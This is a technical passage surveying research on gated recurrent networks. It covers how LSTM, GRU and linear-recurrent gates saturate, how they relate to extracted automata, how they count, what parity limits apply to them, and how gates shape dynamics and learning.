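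Clamping an MGU's gate only in the blend tests whether the gate protects the memory, and clamping it in the candidate too tests its whole effect.

A stricter version replaces each gate's value at every step with that gate's average for the current arrow. If the network still classifies long strings as well as before, one fixed vector of gate values per arrow is enough for the task. That would be strong evidence that the automaton explains the gates.

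Researchers have made similar swaps in other networks. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* found that replacing an internal vector in a transformer with one from a different state changed the output more than replacing it with one from the same state. The difference was 0.227 when the symbols made the states easy to identify and 0.002 when they made it hard. In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) added an LSTM-style memory cell to a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly. They swapped the cell's contents between two inputs, not the values of a single gate, and some of what the model recalled then came from the other input.

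### Whether trained gates behave like switches

The automaton is easiest to connect to gates that are saturated, meaning fully open or fully closed. Merrill and colleagues consider networks with saturated gates a reasonable approximation for studying what real networks can do. Measurements of trained gates support this approximation for some layers and contradict it for others.

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. It counted a gate as saturated when its value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. In a three-layer LSTM, the gates of the upper two layers were saturated much of the time. Several forget gates were almost always above 0.9, so their cells kept information for very long periods, and no forget gate was consistently below 0.1. The gates in the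 first layer were much less saturated. Karpathy and his colleagues found this in all their models but could not explain it.

In the first layer of Karpathy and colleagues' GRU, the reset gates were almost never above 0.9 and the update gates were rarely below 0.1. This shows only that the units rarely held their values unchanged. They concluded that the layer hardly used its previous hidden state, which goes too far because an update gate of 0.5 still keeps half of the old value.

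*Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (Li, He and colleagues, 2018) examined an LSTM that translated German into English. It describes most of the input and forget gate values as around 0.5 and later as spread fairly evenly, so on either description the gates did not act as switches. But the values came only from the first layer of the decoder, the half of the network that writes the translation. Karpathy and colleagues had also found weak saturation in first layers, so the two studies do not conflict. In *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017), the first layer of an LSTM that classifies radio signals was not highly saturated either, although the plots cover only one signal.

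Intermediate gate values affect the network's performance. In an ordinary LSTM that predicts the next word, Li and colleagues replaced the weight matrices of the input and forget gates with simpler, rank-64 approximations, and perplexity rose from 52.8 to 65.5. Treating every gate as open or closed could therefore misdescribe such a network badly.

A network's size can also affect how its gates behave. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. With 1,024 units, the update gates closed sharply, and different groups of units closed at different positions in the sequence, so each group stored a different symbol. With 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, but the network still repeated 97 per cent of sequences without a mistake.

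The small GRU kept the symbols apart by closing its gates gradually, so that each later symbol entered the hidden state at a smaller scale that marked its position. Csordás and colleagues tested this by subtracting one symbol's vector at the right scale and adding another's. The GRU then produced the intended sequence 87 per cent of the time. Rounding these gates to 0 or 1 would destroy the scales, but clamping each gate to its average for the position might leave the answers unchanged.

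This task would also be hard to analyze one transition at a time. With 30 possible symbols, an automaton that remembers a sequence of nine needs about 20 trillion states, so one would have to group the gate values by position instead.

More recent papers often report gate values as averages, which can't show whether gates are saturated. *TextNCA* (2026) describes a language model that updates its state with a GRU over 12 steps. Its update gate averaged about 0.30 over several middle steps and 0.62 at the end. An average of 0.30 could mean that every value is 0.30, or that 30 per cent of the values are 1 and the rest are 0. The standard deviation would be 0 in the first case and about 0.46 in the second.

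### Training that pushes values to the extremes

Li and colleagues also found a way to make the gates of an LSTM more like switches. During training, they add random noise to the input and forget gates:

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha + \log U - \log(1-U)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weighted sum that normally goes into the sigmoid, $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which they set to 0.9. If $\alpha = 0$, the middle 80 per cent of gate values range from 0.08 to 0.92, so the gate is unreliable. If $\alpha = 5$, they range from 0.96 to almost exactly 1. Training can therefore produce a reliable gate only by making $\alpha$ strongly positive or strongly negative.

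Afterwards, the forget gates were mostly near 0 or 1, and performance improved slightly. Test perplexity on the Penn TreeBank fell from 57.3 to 56.1, and the BLEU score for German-to-English translation, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 31.00 to 31.95. The gates also became less sensitive to their exact weights, and the same rank-64 approximation raised perplexity only from 52.1 to 56.0. Pushing the output gates towards 0 and 1 as well made performance worse, so Li and colleagues left those gates as they were.

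A gate can be saturated without being informative about transitions. The input gates in the translation network were mostly close to 1, and a gate that is open on every transition cannot distinguish between them. The forget gates look more promising because, in the sentences that Li and colleagues examined, low forget values were mostly on punctuation, conjunctions and other words at the edges of clauses, where it makes sense to clear the memory.

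Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, got a similar effect by adding noise to SRNs. In these networks the hidden state saturated, so the result is not evidence about gates. They added the noise before the tanh function, in proportion to each unit's previous value, and used a penalty that switched off units the network did not need. On the third Tomita grammar, only four of the 20 units stayed active, always near −1 or 1. Their values formed eight clusters, which minimisation reduced to the correct five-state automaton (the strings included a separator symbol).

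These networks were also very stable. After small random disturbances, the hidden state returned to the right cluster within a few steps. The networks made no errors on strings of a million symbols, whereas an ordinary LSTM began to fail on the same grammar after about 300,000. A network this stable would also compensate for small errors in a clamped gate, so it could pass the clamping test even if the average was slightly wrong.

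Newer work on exact automata in trained networks also uses cells without gates. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) trained an SRN with two hidden units to add binary numbers, using a special loss function and as few as 16 examples. The network has to store whether to carry a 1. Anselmi proved that the network's hidden states stay in separate regions however long the numbers are, so its sums are always correct.

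An LSTM trained with Li and colleagues' gate noise on a Tomita grammar would be a natural test of the matching procedure, because the correct automaton is known and the input and forget gates should be close to 0 or 1. The result would apply only to networks trained this way, since the noise changes how the gates work.

### Gates that stop varying

A gate also loses its connection to the automaton if it becomes constant. In *Structured Sparsification of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs with penalties that push weights to zero, including all the weights that feed one gate of one unit. If those weights all reach zero, the gate always equals $\sigma(b)$, where $b$ is its bias.

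On IMDB film reviews, this reduced an LSTM from 128 units to four with almost no loss of accuracy (83.98 per cent, down from 84.1). Lobacheva and colleagues count the candidate as a gate, which gives four units 16 gates, and only six of these still varied. If the six include all four candidates, only two of the input, forget and output gates still responded to the input. Matching such a network's gates to an automaton would be far easier than matching the hundreds in the original.

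Which gates stayed active depended on the task. Most output gates became constant in a network that classifies text, which only has to produce an output at the end. A network that predicts the next character needed nearly all its gates, and 1,563 of the 1,616 still varied.

In the second layer of a network that predicts the next word, the output gate was the only gate that still varied in many units. With the other gates and the candidate constant, the cell state of such a unit soon moves so far in one direction that its tanh stays at 1 or −1. The hidden value is then $o_t$ or $-o_t$, so the output gate has become the unit's state and no longer controls access to a memory. Its values could match the arrows of an automaton very well, but calling it a gate would be misleading.

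Lobacheva and colleagues found similar patterns when they penalised individual weights without grouping them by gate. They conclude that the structure exists in LSTMs anyway and depends on the task. The evidence is incomplete, because penalising individual weights also pushes gates towards being constant. An LSTM trained without any such penalty may use more of its gates.

### The closest existing matches

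Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) give the most detailed account of individual gates in a trained network, in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They studied how an LSTM with two layers of 650 units makes a verb agree with its subject. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to store the fact that "boys" is plural while it processes "near the car". In an automaton that tracks number, the subject should change the state, and the words between the subject and the verb should be self-loops.

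Two units behaved much like this. Unit 988 stored singular subjects and unit 776 stored plural ones. Each unit's input gate opened for a subject of its own number and then closed, though not fully by the next word. The forget gate cleared the cell at the subject and then stayed close to 1 until the verb.

Lakretz and colleagues set each unit's activation to zero in turn. In sentences like the example, with a plural subject and a singular noun between it and the verb, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 92 to 48 per cent, which is no better than guessing. With a singular subject and a plural noun in between, removing unit 988 reduced accuracy from 87 to 54 per cent. When the subject and verb were close together, removing any single unit did little harm, but removing ten other units that tracked the most recent noun did more damage than removing random sets of ten. A gate may therefore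 still have a role even if clamping it alone has no effect.

They also found a likely source of the gates' behaviour in another unit, 1150, which stays active from the subject to the verb. Its connections to the forget gates of both number units are exceptionally positive, and those to their input gates exceptionally negative, by 7 to 16 standard deviations. When active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their stored values and block input from new nouns.

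The missing step is an intervention on the gates themselves. Setting a unit's activation to zero removes everything it contributes, so it shows that the unit matters but not that its forget gate preserves the subject's number. Clamping that gate to 0 for one word between subject and verb would test this. If accuracy fell about as far as it did when the whole unit was removed, the gate would be preserving the number, as the plots suggest.

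Fan and colleagues provide newer evidence from a much simpler task. A GRU with ten units reads 100 symbols and has to decide whether two of them, each a 0 or a 1, differ. The other symbols are irrelevant. The GRU succeeded when the two relevant symbols were close together near the end of 40 per cent of the training strings, but failed when they were always at opposite ends. In the successful run, the update gate mostly kept the old state on irrelevant symbols and changed it more on relevant ones. The failed run showed no clear separation, so the pattern came from training, not from the cell's design.

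Fan and colleagues warn that average gate values do not determine whether the state is preserved, so they also measured how far the hidden state moved. It moved less on irrelevant symbols than on relevant ones. An LSTM gave similar results. These plots show individual runs, with gate values averaged over all units. Fan and colleagues did not intervene on the gates.

Their task also shows why the choice of automaton matters. A two-state automaton that tracks only whether the number of 1s is odd is enough for the task, and a 0 leaves its state unchanged. A five-state automaton that also counts the relevant symbols gives the same answer on every string in the task, but both 0 and 1 always change its state. The GRU wrote on 0s as well as 1s, which fits the five-state automaton better. Grouping gate values by symbol cannot show which automaton fits better, because it mixes the first relevant symbol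 with the second. Grouping them by arrow would separate the two positions, and swapping gate values between those positions would show whether the network depends on the difference.

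## What a finite automaton cannot show about gates

Some networks follow rules that no finite automaton can express in full. The standard example is the language $a^nb^n$, whose strings contain some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. To check such a string, a network has to count the a's, and their number has no upper limit. This counting is easy with the gates of an LSTM but hard with those of a GRU.

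### Counting on aaabbb

Suppose that the candidate is 1 when the network reads an a and −1 when it reads a b. If an LSTM unit holds its forget and input gates at 1, its equation reduces to $c_t = c_{t-1} + \tilde c_t$, so the cell state goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. A GRU unit with the same candidate can only move part or all of the way from its old value to the candidate:

| | a | a | a | b | b | b |
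|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GRU unit, update gate at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| GRU unit, update gate at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | −0.063 | −0.531 | −0.766 |

The LSTM's cell ends at 0 on a string of any length with as many a's as b's. That includes abab, so other units have to record whether an a has come after a b. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, describe this combination as a finite automaton with counters attached. The gates can also hold a counter (input 0, forget 1) or reset it (both 0). Hao's hand-built counter network relies on the same additive update.

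With its update gate at 1, the GRU unit's state depends only on the last letter. With the gate at 0.5, the state ends at −0.25 on ab, −0.56 on aabb and −0.77 on aaabbb. But it ends at −0.63 on abb, between the values for aabb and aaabbb, so no threshold separates the correct strings from the others.

Weiss and colleagues mention that a GRU can also count by shrinking a unit by a fixed fraction at each symbol. If two units start at 1, and one halves on each a and the other on each b, both are at 1/8 after aaabbb. In general, the units are equal if and only if the counts are. But the values for counts of $n$ and $n+1$ differ by only $2^{-(n+1)}$, which is less than a millionth by $n = 19$. Shrinking by 1 per cent instead of half keeps the difference at 0.004 for $n = 100$, but the update gate then has to stay at exactly 0.01 on every counting step. Saturated values are much easier to learn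 and maintain during training, because a large enough weight produces them.

### Networks that learned to count

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units on $a^nb^n$, with $n$ up to 100, and on $a^nb^nc^n$, with $n$ up to 50. Both kinds reached full accuracy on the strings used to monitor training, but they differed on further tests:

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$: first failures | after $n = 256$ | accepts one b too many after $n = 38$ |
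| $a^nb^n$: accuracy on 1,000 test strings | 100% | 87.0% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$: first failures | after $n = 100$ | accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's |
| $a^nb^nc^n$: accuracy on 1,000 test strings | 98.6% | 86.9% |

Plots of the LSTMs' cell states show particular units rising and falling steadily with the letters. The GRUs' plots show no clear counters.

The LSTM's failures also fit the counting explanation. Beyond $n = 256$, it rejected $a^nb^n$ and accepted strings with one extra $b$. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to gates that were not fully saturated, so that an $a$ might add 0.99 to the cell and a $b$ subtract only 0.98. The cell would then reach exactly 0 after 98 $a$'s and 99 $b$'s.

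Counting requires a forget gate extremely close to 1. A value of 0.95 is above the threshold that Karpathy and colleagues used for saturation, but with the other values unchanged, it would leave the cell at −0.41 after aaabbb and at −3.2 after ten a's followed by ten b's.

Merrill found in 2019 that GRUs and SRNs can count further than this. He trained networks with only two hidden units to predict the next symbol in $a^nb^nc$, with $n$ between 5 and 1,000, and tested them with $n$ between 2,000 and 2,200. All three kinds of network predicted the c correctly every time, and their overall accuracy was at least 99.9 per cent. Merrill suggests that networks learn to count more easily by predicting every symbol than by classifying whole strings. The counts may not have been exact, because each test string has more than 4,000 symbols and 99.9 per cent accuracy allows a few mistakes in each.

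When Merrill added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the memory at every step, accuracy fell to 50 per cent for the SRN and 54 per cent for the GRU, while the LSTM stayed at 99.9 per cent. The noisy SRN and GRU still predicted every c correctly, presumably because they also predicted c in place of most b's. Noise of this size disrupts a state confined between −1 and 1 far more than a cell state that can reach 2,000. A GRU can learn to count over a long range, but only by using small differences in its state that noise easily destroys.

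### What the proofs assume

Merrill's proof that GRUs recognise only regular languages depends on saturation, meaning that every gate is at 0 or 1 and every candidate is at −1 or 1. A saturated GRU unit either keeps its value at each step or changes to −1 or 1. If it starts from 0, it can only be at −1, 0 or 1, so a GRU with $k$ units has at most $3^k$ states. Each of an LSTM's $k$ cells can take any whole value from $-n$ to $n$ after $n$ symbols, which allows up to $(2n+1)^k$ combinations. For ten units and 100 symbols, these limits are 59,049 for the GRU and about $10^{23}$ for the LSTM.

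Merrill's other assumption is that the number of bits in each value grows with the logarithm of the string's length, which is just enough to store a count. With a fixed number of bits, an LSTM has finitely many states too, so every network on a real computer is in principle a finite automaton, but one with far too many states to draw. Counting also eventually fails. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Describing an LSTM as a counter is still useful because the description is short and stays accurate over a very long range.

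Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, compares saturated LSTMs with counter machines in more detail. A classical counter machine can only test whether a counter is zero, whereas an LSTM can test whether a counter is above some threshold. Merrill proves that this difference doesn't change which languages counter machines recognise, but he does not prove that every saturated LSTM is equivalent to a classical counter machine. The simplified machines that Weiss and colleagues showed LSTMs can imitate are weaker, and cannot recognise strings of $m$ a's followed by $2m$ b's, because each letter changes a counter by at most 1 and always in the same way.

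If we know that a network only counts, we also know some of what it can't do. In a notation that puts the operator first, "or 0 1" is a well-formed logical expression. One counter can check that an expression is well formed by adding 1 for each two-place operator and subtracting 1 for each value, since a complete expression ends at −1. Merrill proves that no counter machine of this kind can work out whether such expressions are true. A network that only counts could therefore score perfectly on whether expressions are well formed without being able to tell which are true.

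### What extraction does to a counter

An automaton that accepts $a^nb^n$ for every $n$ from 1 to $N$, and rejects all other strings, needs $2N+2$ states. It has $N+1$ states for the number of a's so far, $N$ for the number of b's still due once the b's have begun, and one for strings that can no longer be accepted. It therefore needs 8 states for $N = 3$ and 514 for $N = 256$, the value up to which the LSTM was reliable.

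The LSTM adds 1 for an a and subtracts 1 for a b, whatever the length of the string. The automaton has a separate arrow for each step of the count, and nothing in it marks the state for 101 a's as one more than the state for 100. Matching gates to arrows would not help, because the forget and input gates of the counting unit are at 1 on every arrow. The counter works only because these gates stay open, but a researcher could easily conclude that they do nothing. The lack of a fixed set of states may also partly explain why networks trained on context-free languages clustered so badly.

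The automaton grows in this way in the balanced-parentheses experiments of *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, where each automaton that $L^*$ proposed was correct up to some depth of nesting and each counterexample added one more level. Because this happened with both the GRU and the LSTM, the growth shows that a network handles nesting, but not whether it uses an open-ended counter or one that works only over a limited range. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) found similar growth in automata with weighted arrows, where increasing a search parameter from 5 to 15 raised the depth from one to two.

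One can recover the rule from how the automata grow. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, compare each automaton that $L^*$ proposes with the next and look for a piece that is added repeatedly. For $a^nb^n$, $L^*$ proposed 18 automata for a small LSTM, and 16 of the additions were the same piece. Their algorithm turns such a pattern into a grammar, in this case "write ab, or put an a before and a b after a string you already have". It found the correct grammar for 10 of 15 languages and a partly correct one for another.

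The grammar covers strings of any length, but the network's count eventually drifts. Yellin and Weiss see this difference as an advantage, because the grammar can correct the network on long strings. It is a limitation for explaining gates, because the method uses only the sequence of automata, and a GRU that counted over a limited range could produce the same grammar as an LSTM.

### How to notice a counter

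One can look for a counter by repeating the extraction with longer strings and recording the number of states after minimisation. The number stays at four for a network that has learned the three-zeros language. If the network counts, each further level adds the same number of states (two for $a^nb^n$), and the counterexamples lengthen regularly. A badly trained network can also produce a growing automaton, like the one with 134 states for email addresses, but its new states are unlikely to repeat a pattern.

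Fidelity on random strings does not reveal that an automaton can count only to a fixed limit. Among the 1,048,576 strings of length 20, only one has the form $a^nb^n$, so an automaton that recognizes the pattern up to $n = 9$ agrees with a correct network on all the others. Better tests use $a^nb^n$ and near misses such as $a^nb^{n+1}$, with $n$ larger than in training. If the automaton keeps growing, the next step is to plot the cell states along one long string. A counter appears as a staircase with steps of nearly equal height.

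### Parity and the range of a gate

In some recurrent networks, the permitted range of a gate determines which automata the network can represent at all. Linear recurrent networks, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, apply no nonlinear function to the state between one step and the next, which lets them process all positions of a sequence in parallel during training. In the simplest kind, each unit computes

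$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t).$$

The multiplier $a$ is a forget gate that depends only on the layer's current input, as in the rational networks of Peng and colleagues. In Mamba, $a$ lies between 0 and 1.

Parity is the task of deciding whether a binary string contains an odd number of 1s. An automaton needs two states, and each 1 switches between them. One linear unit, which updates its state $h$ to $ah + b$, can do the same if the multiplier $a$ may be negative. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) show this in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. For the symbol 1, they set $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, so $h$ becomes $1 - h$. For the symbol 0, they set $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so $h$ stays the same. Starting from $h = 0$, the string 1101 takes the state to 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the final 1 means "odd".

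A string of 1s shows why a multiplier between 0 and 1 cannot replace the −1. The correct answer alternates at every step, but $a$ and $b$ never change. With $b = 1$ the states are:

| Multiplier | State after each of six 1s |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.938, 1.969 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.688, 0.656 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |

At 0.5 the state approaches 2, and with limited precision it eventually stops changing, so the network can no longer distinguish odd counts from even ones. At 1 the unit counts the 1s, but the count outgrows the available precision, and the rest of the network would have to determine whether an ever larger number is odd or even. At −0.5 the state also settles, so a negative multiplier is not enough by itself, and the gate has to be saturated at the negative end of its range.

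*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proved the limit for networks in which every unit has its own non-negative multiplier. Grazzi and colleagues extended it to networks that multiply the state by a matrix. Such a network cannot solve parity for strings of every length, however many layers it has, if the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state along particular directions) are all real and non-negative. A network with this limit might still learn parity on short strings, and an extraction from those strings could return the correct two-state automaton. One could predict from the gate's range, but not from the automaton, that the network will eventually fail on longer strings.

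The remedy is simple. For Mamba, Grazzi and colleagues replaced each multiplier $s$ with $2s - 1$, which extends its range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] at no extra computational cost. They made a similar change to DeltaNet, then trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on 40 to 256. These are the best scores from three runs, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Network | Range | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
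|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 |

The theory also fits the second task, in which Mamba improved much less. On a string of identical symbols, a unit with a real multiplier ends up at one value or alternates between two, so it cannot cycle through the three remainders needed to count modulo 3. A rotation by 120 degrees produces such a cycle because it returns the state to its starting point after three steps. DeltaNet's matrix can reflect the state when negative eigenvalues are allowed, and two reflections make a rotation. Mamba's recurrence updates each unit separately, so it cannot rotate the state.

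### Later work on the parity limit

The gate must also depend on the input, and this has to happen in the same layer that has negative multipliers. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) studied stacks in which one layer has input-dependent but non-negative multipliers and another has fixed negative multipliers. Such a stack can compute the parity of strings of only 1s, because a fixed multiplier of −1 flips the state's sign at every step. But it can't solve parity in general, where the state has to flip on a 1 and stay the same on a 0.

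Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) show in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* that state space models, the family that includes Mamba, recognise only regular languages when their numbers have a fixed width, but can count when precision is unlimited. They also find that what these models can express depends strongly on the type of gate.

A network that can represent a solution may not learn it in training. Complex multipliers can rotate a state even without mixing units, but *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) cites evidence that networks with such multipliers often fail to learn solutions that work on longer strings, even for tracking the order of three objects. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), however, DeltaNet with the range [−1, 1] learned to follow permutations in traces of Python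 code, a task on which transformers failed.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, also used the wider range in a large language model with 7 billion parameters. Three quarters of its layers are Gated DeltaNet, which adds a decay gate to DeltaNet. They note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 do not use the wider range. Olmo Hybrid matched a similar transformer on a test of general knowledge after 49 per cent fewer training tokens. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative eigenvalues, because the transformer has no recurrent layers.

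*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) showed that the parity limit depends on an assumption in the proof by Grazzi and colleagues, that the network multiplies without rounding. With rounding, a Gated DeltaNet whose eigenvalues are all non-negative can recognise strings with an even number of a's and no other letters, which the theorem had seemed to rule out.

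Even with rounding, however, the state in the one-unit example can't alternate on a string of identical symbols if $a$ is not negative. A larger old state never gives a smaller new one, and rounding preserves that order, so the state can only keep rising, keep falling or stay where it is. The exception needs a matrix that mixes several units.

Trained networks also did better than the original prediction. The same study trained models with 275 million parameters on up to 256 changes to a set of variables and tested them on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues stayed accurate throughout on tasks that repeatedly add to a variable modulo some number, although the parity limit had suggested it could not do this kind of task. The range of the eigenvalues mattered on harder tasks, in which variables swap values. Models with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate up to roughly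 ten times the training length, while those without them began to fail as soon as the strings were longer than in training.

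## Whether a description by gates captures the mechanism

Researchers disagree about whether gates belong in an explanation of a trained recurrent network. Some treat the automaton as the explanation and the gates as one of many ways to implement it. Others think that gates control how the network's state changes over time, or that gates matter mainly in training. Some of these views answer different questions and can be true together, but others make conflicting predictions that experiments could test.

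### The automaton as the explanation

Someone who has a network's automaton can predict the network's answer to any string without knowing any gate values. Two networks can also share an automaton while their gates do opposite things. One view is therefore that gate values are details of one implementation, like the wiring of a pocket calculator.

Automata can also help explain how a network learns. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe trained a network of 100 ungated ReLU units on parity, using every binary string of up to ten symbols. The trained network was accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

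To find out how this happened, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. They counted two hidden vectors as the same state if the distance between them was within 1 per cent of the vectors' standard deviation. The automaton had few states at first, because small random weights give every string nearly the same vector. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, so the network had memorised its training set. Once the training error reached zero, states began to merge. When enough had merged for every arrow to lead back to an existing state, the network became accurate on strings of all lengths at once.

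The merging follows from the continuity of the network's functions. The strings 11 and 0110 both contain an even number of 1s, so every continuation has the same correct answer after either of them. If the network is right about 11 but wrong about 0110, gradient descent can correct the error by moving the second hidden vector towards the first, since nearby vectors give similar outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe derive that two nearby vectors merge if their strings agree on every continuation in the training data and, roughly,

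$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of those continuations, $n$ is the length of the shortest one, and $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two strings. $G$ is the factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between hidden vectors, and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the type of network.

With $G = 0.1$ and $n = 0$, two strings of two symbols share 511 continuations in this training set, so the right-hand side is about 51,000. Two strings of eight symbols share only seven continuations, but the right-hand side is 700 million. Longer strings therefore merge more easily, and some short ones never merge.

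The experiment fits this account. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every continuation. The final automaton had far more states than parity needs, but minimisation reduced it to the correct two. Accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to perfect once the training set was large enough and the initial weights small enough. Networks with tanh units and random languages with up to seven states gave similar results.

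The derivation treats the network as a set of arbitrary smooth functions and includes no gates, which is a strong argument for calling gates an implementation detail. But gates can change $G$. In a GRU with small random weights and no biases, the update gate starts near 0.5, so each step keeps about half of the old state and $G$ is about 0.5. For two strings of eight symbols, the right-hand side then falls from 700 million to about 1,800. Whether that prevents merging depends on $C$, and van Rossem and Saxe trained no gated networks. Still, their condition implies that gates could affect whether a network arrives at a finite automaton.

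### Gates as controls on dynamics

*Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) studies how a small disturbance of the hidden state changes over time in networks with random weights. The change depends on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to about a thousandth of its size in ten steps, whereas with 0.99, more than a third of it remains after a hundred.

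The result is simplest when the hidden state is zero. Can and colleagues use the convention in which an update gate of 1 keeps the old state. If 1 instead overwrites it, as in the GRU equations given earlier, the eigenvalues of a large GRU fill a disc in the complex plane with centre $1-z$ and radius $z\,r\,a$. Here $z$ and $r$ are the update and reset gates, and $a$ measures the size of the candidate's recurrent weights. With $a = 1$:

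| Update gate | Reset gate | Centre | Radius | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |

Closing the update gate moves the whole disc towards 1, so disturbances in every direction last longer. Opening the reset gate widens the disc. The largest eigenvalue is below 1 exactly when $ra < 1$, regardless of the update gate, so the reset gate controls whether disturbances die out and the update gate controls how quickly.

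Away from zero, different units have different gate values. As the weights into the update gates grow, the gates act like switches, and the share of eigenvalues at 1 approaches the share of units that hold their old value. Can and colleagues found the same effect for the LSTM's forget gate. The LSTM's input and output gates behave more like the reset gate and mainly affect the size of the largest eigenvalue.

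The reset gate also affects which states the network can settle into. At a fixed point, $h_t = h_{t-1}$, and the GRU equation reduces to $h = \tilde h$ unless the update gate is exactly 0, so the update gate cannot move the fixed points. The reset gate acts inside the candidate $\tilde h$, so it can move them. For $a$ between $\sqrt 2$ and 2, increasing the reset gate's weights takes the network from a single fixed point to many unstable ones and chaotic activity.

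*Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* combines this view with automata by analysing the same network both as a state machine and as a set of dynamical systems, one for each input symbol. A self-loop on the symbol 0 can then be a stable fixed point of the function the network applies when it reads a 0.

The dynamics can reveal weaknesses that the automaton does not show. Suppose a GRU unit records that three zeros have occurred, and its update gate stays at 0.01 afterwards. If the candidate is 0, only 37 per cent of the recorded value remains after 100 more symbols. The nearly closed gate slows the loss, but the record is permanent only if the candidate matches the stored value. The automaton has the same self-loop in both cases, so only the dynamics show that the network with a candidate of 0 will eventually fail.

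Can and colleagues analysed networks with random weights and no changing input, with only a preliminary comparison with trained networks. A network can also keep information without eigenvalues near 1. Hao's hand-built automaton network keeps its record of three zeros through a string of any length, even though a small disturbance disappears almost at once.

### Gates as an aid to learning

Gates can carry information over long distances, but only if the network learns when to open and close them. Fan (2026), in *The Homunculus in Deep Learning*, points out that a gate computes its value from the current input and the old hidden state, much as an SRN computes its state. If an SRN can't learn what to keep, it is unclear why a gate should be able to.

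Fan compares the usual explanation of gates to the homunculus fallacy, which is to explain vision by an observer inside the head who looks at the image from the eyes. This leaves unexplained how the observer sees. Similarly, saying that "the gates decide what to keep" leaves unexplained whatever computes the gates.

The mathematics supports this objection. The gradient for a gate at step $t$ contains the product of the Jacobians of all later steps, the same kind of product that makes gradients vanish in an SRN. The sigmoid adds a factor of $z(1-z)$, which is 0.25 for a half-open gate but only about 0.01 for one at 0.01. An early gate therefore receives little gradient from a distant error unless later gates already let it through.

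Fan tested this on the two-symbol task described earlier, in which the network decides whether two relevant symbols differ. When these symbols were always the first and the last, the accuracy of SRNs fell to chance on fairly short strings. GRUs and LSTMs handled longer strings but also failed as length increased.

Fan then added easy training examples, in which both relevant symbols were among the last ten. GRUs and LSTMs now stayed accurate on much longer strings, although every test string still had the relevant symbols at opposite ends. SRNs remained near chance on long strings, even when they had 24 units instead of 10 to give them a comparable number of weights. Each result is an average over 25 runs.

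In a successful GRU run with 100 symbols, training accuracy rose first while accuracy on the hard strings stayed near chance, and then both rose together. At some point in this run, large gradients reached every position, including the first. In a failed run, the largest gradient shrank by many orders of magnitude between the last symbol and the first.

The easy examples worked best when they were neither too short nor too long. If the relevant symbols were confined to a very small window at the end, there were few irrelevant symbols between or after them, so the network had little chance to learn to ignore irrelevant symbols. A very large window brought back the long distances.

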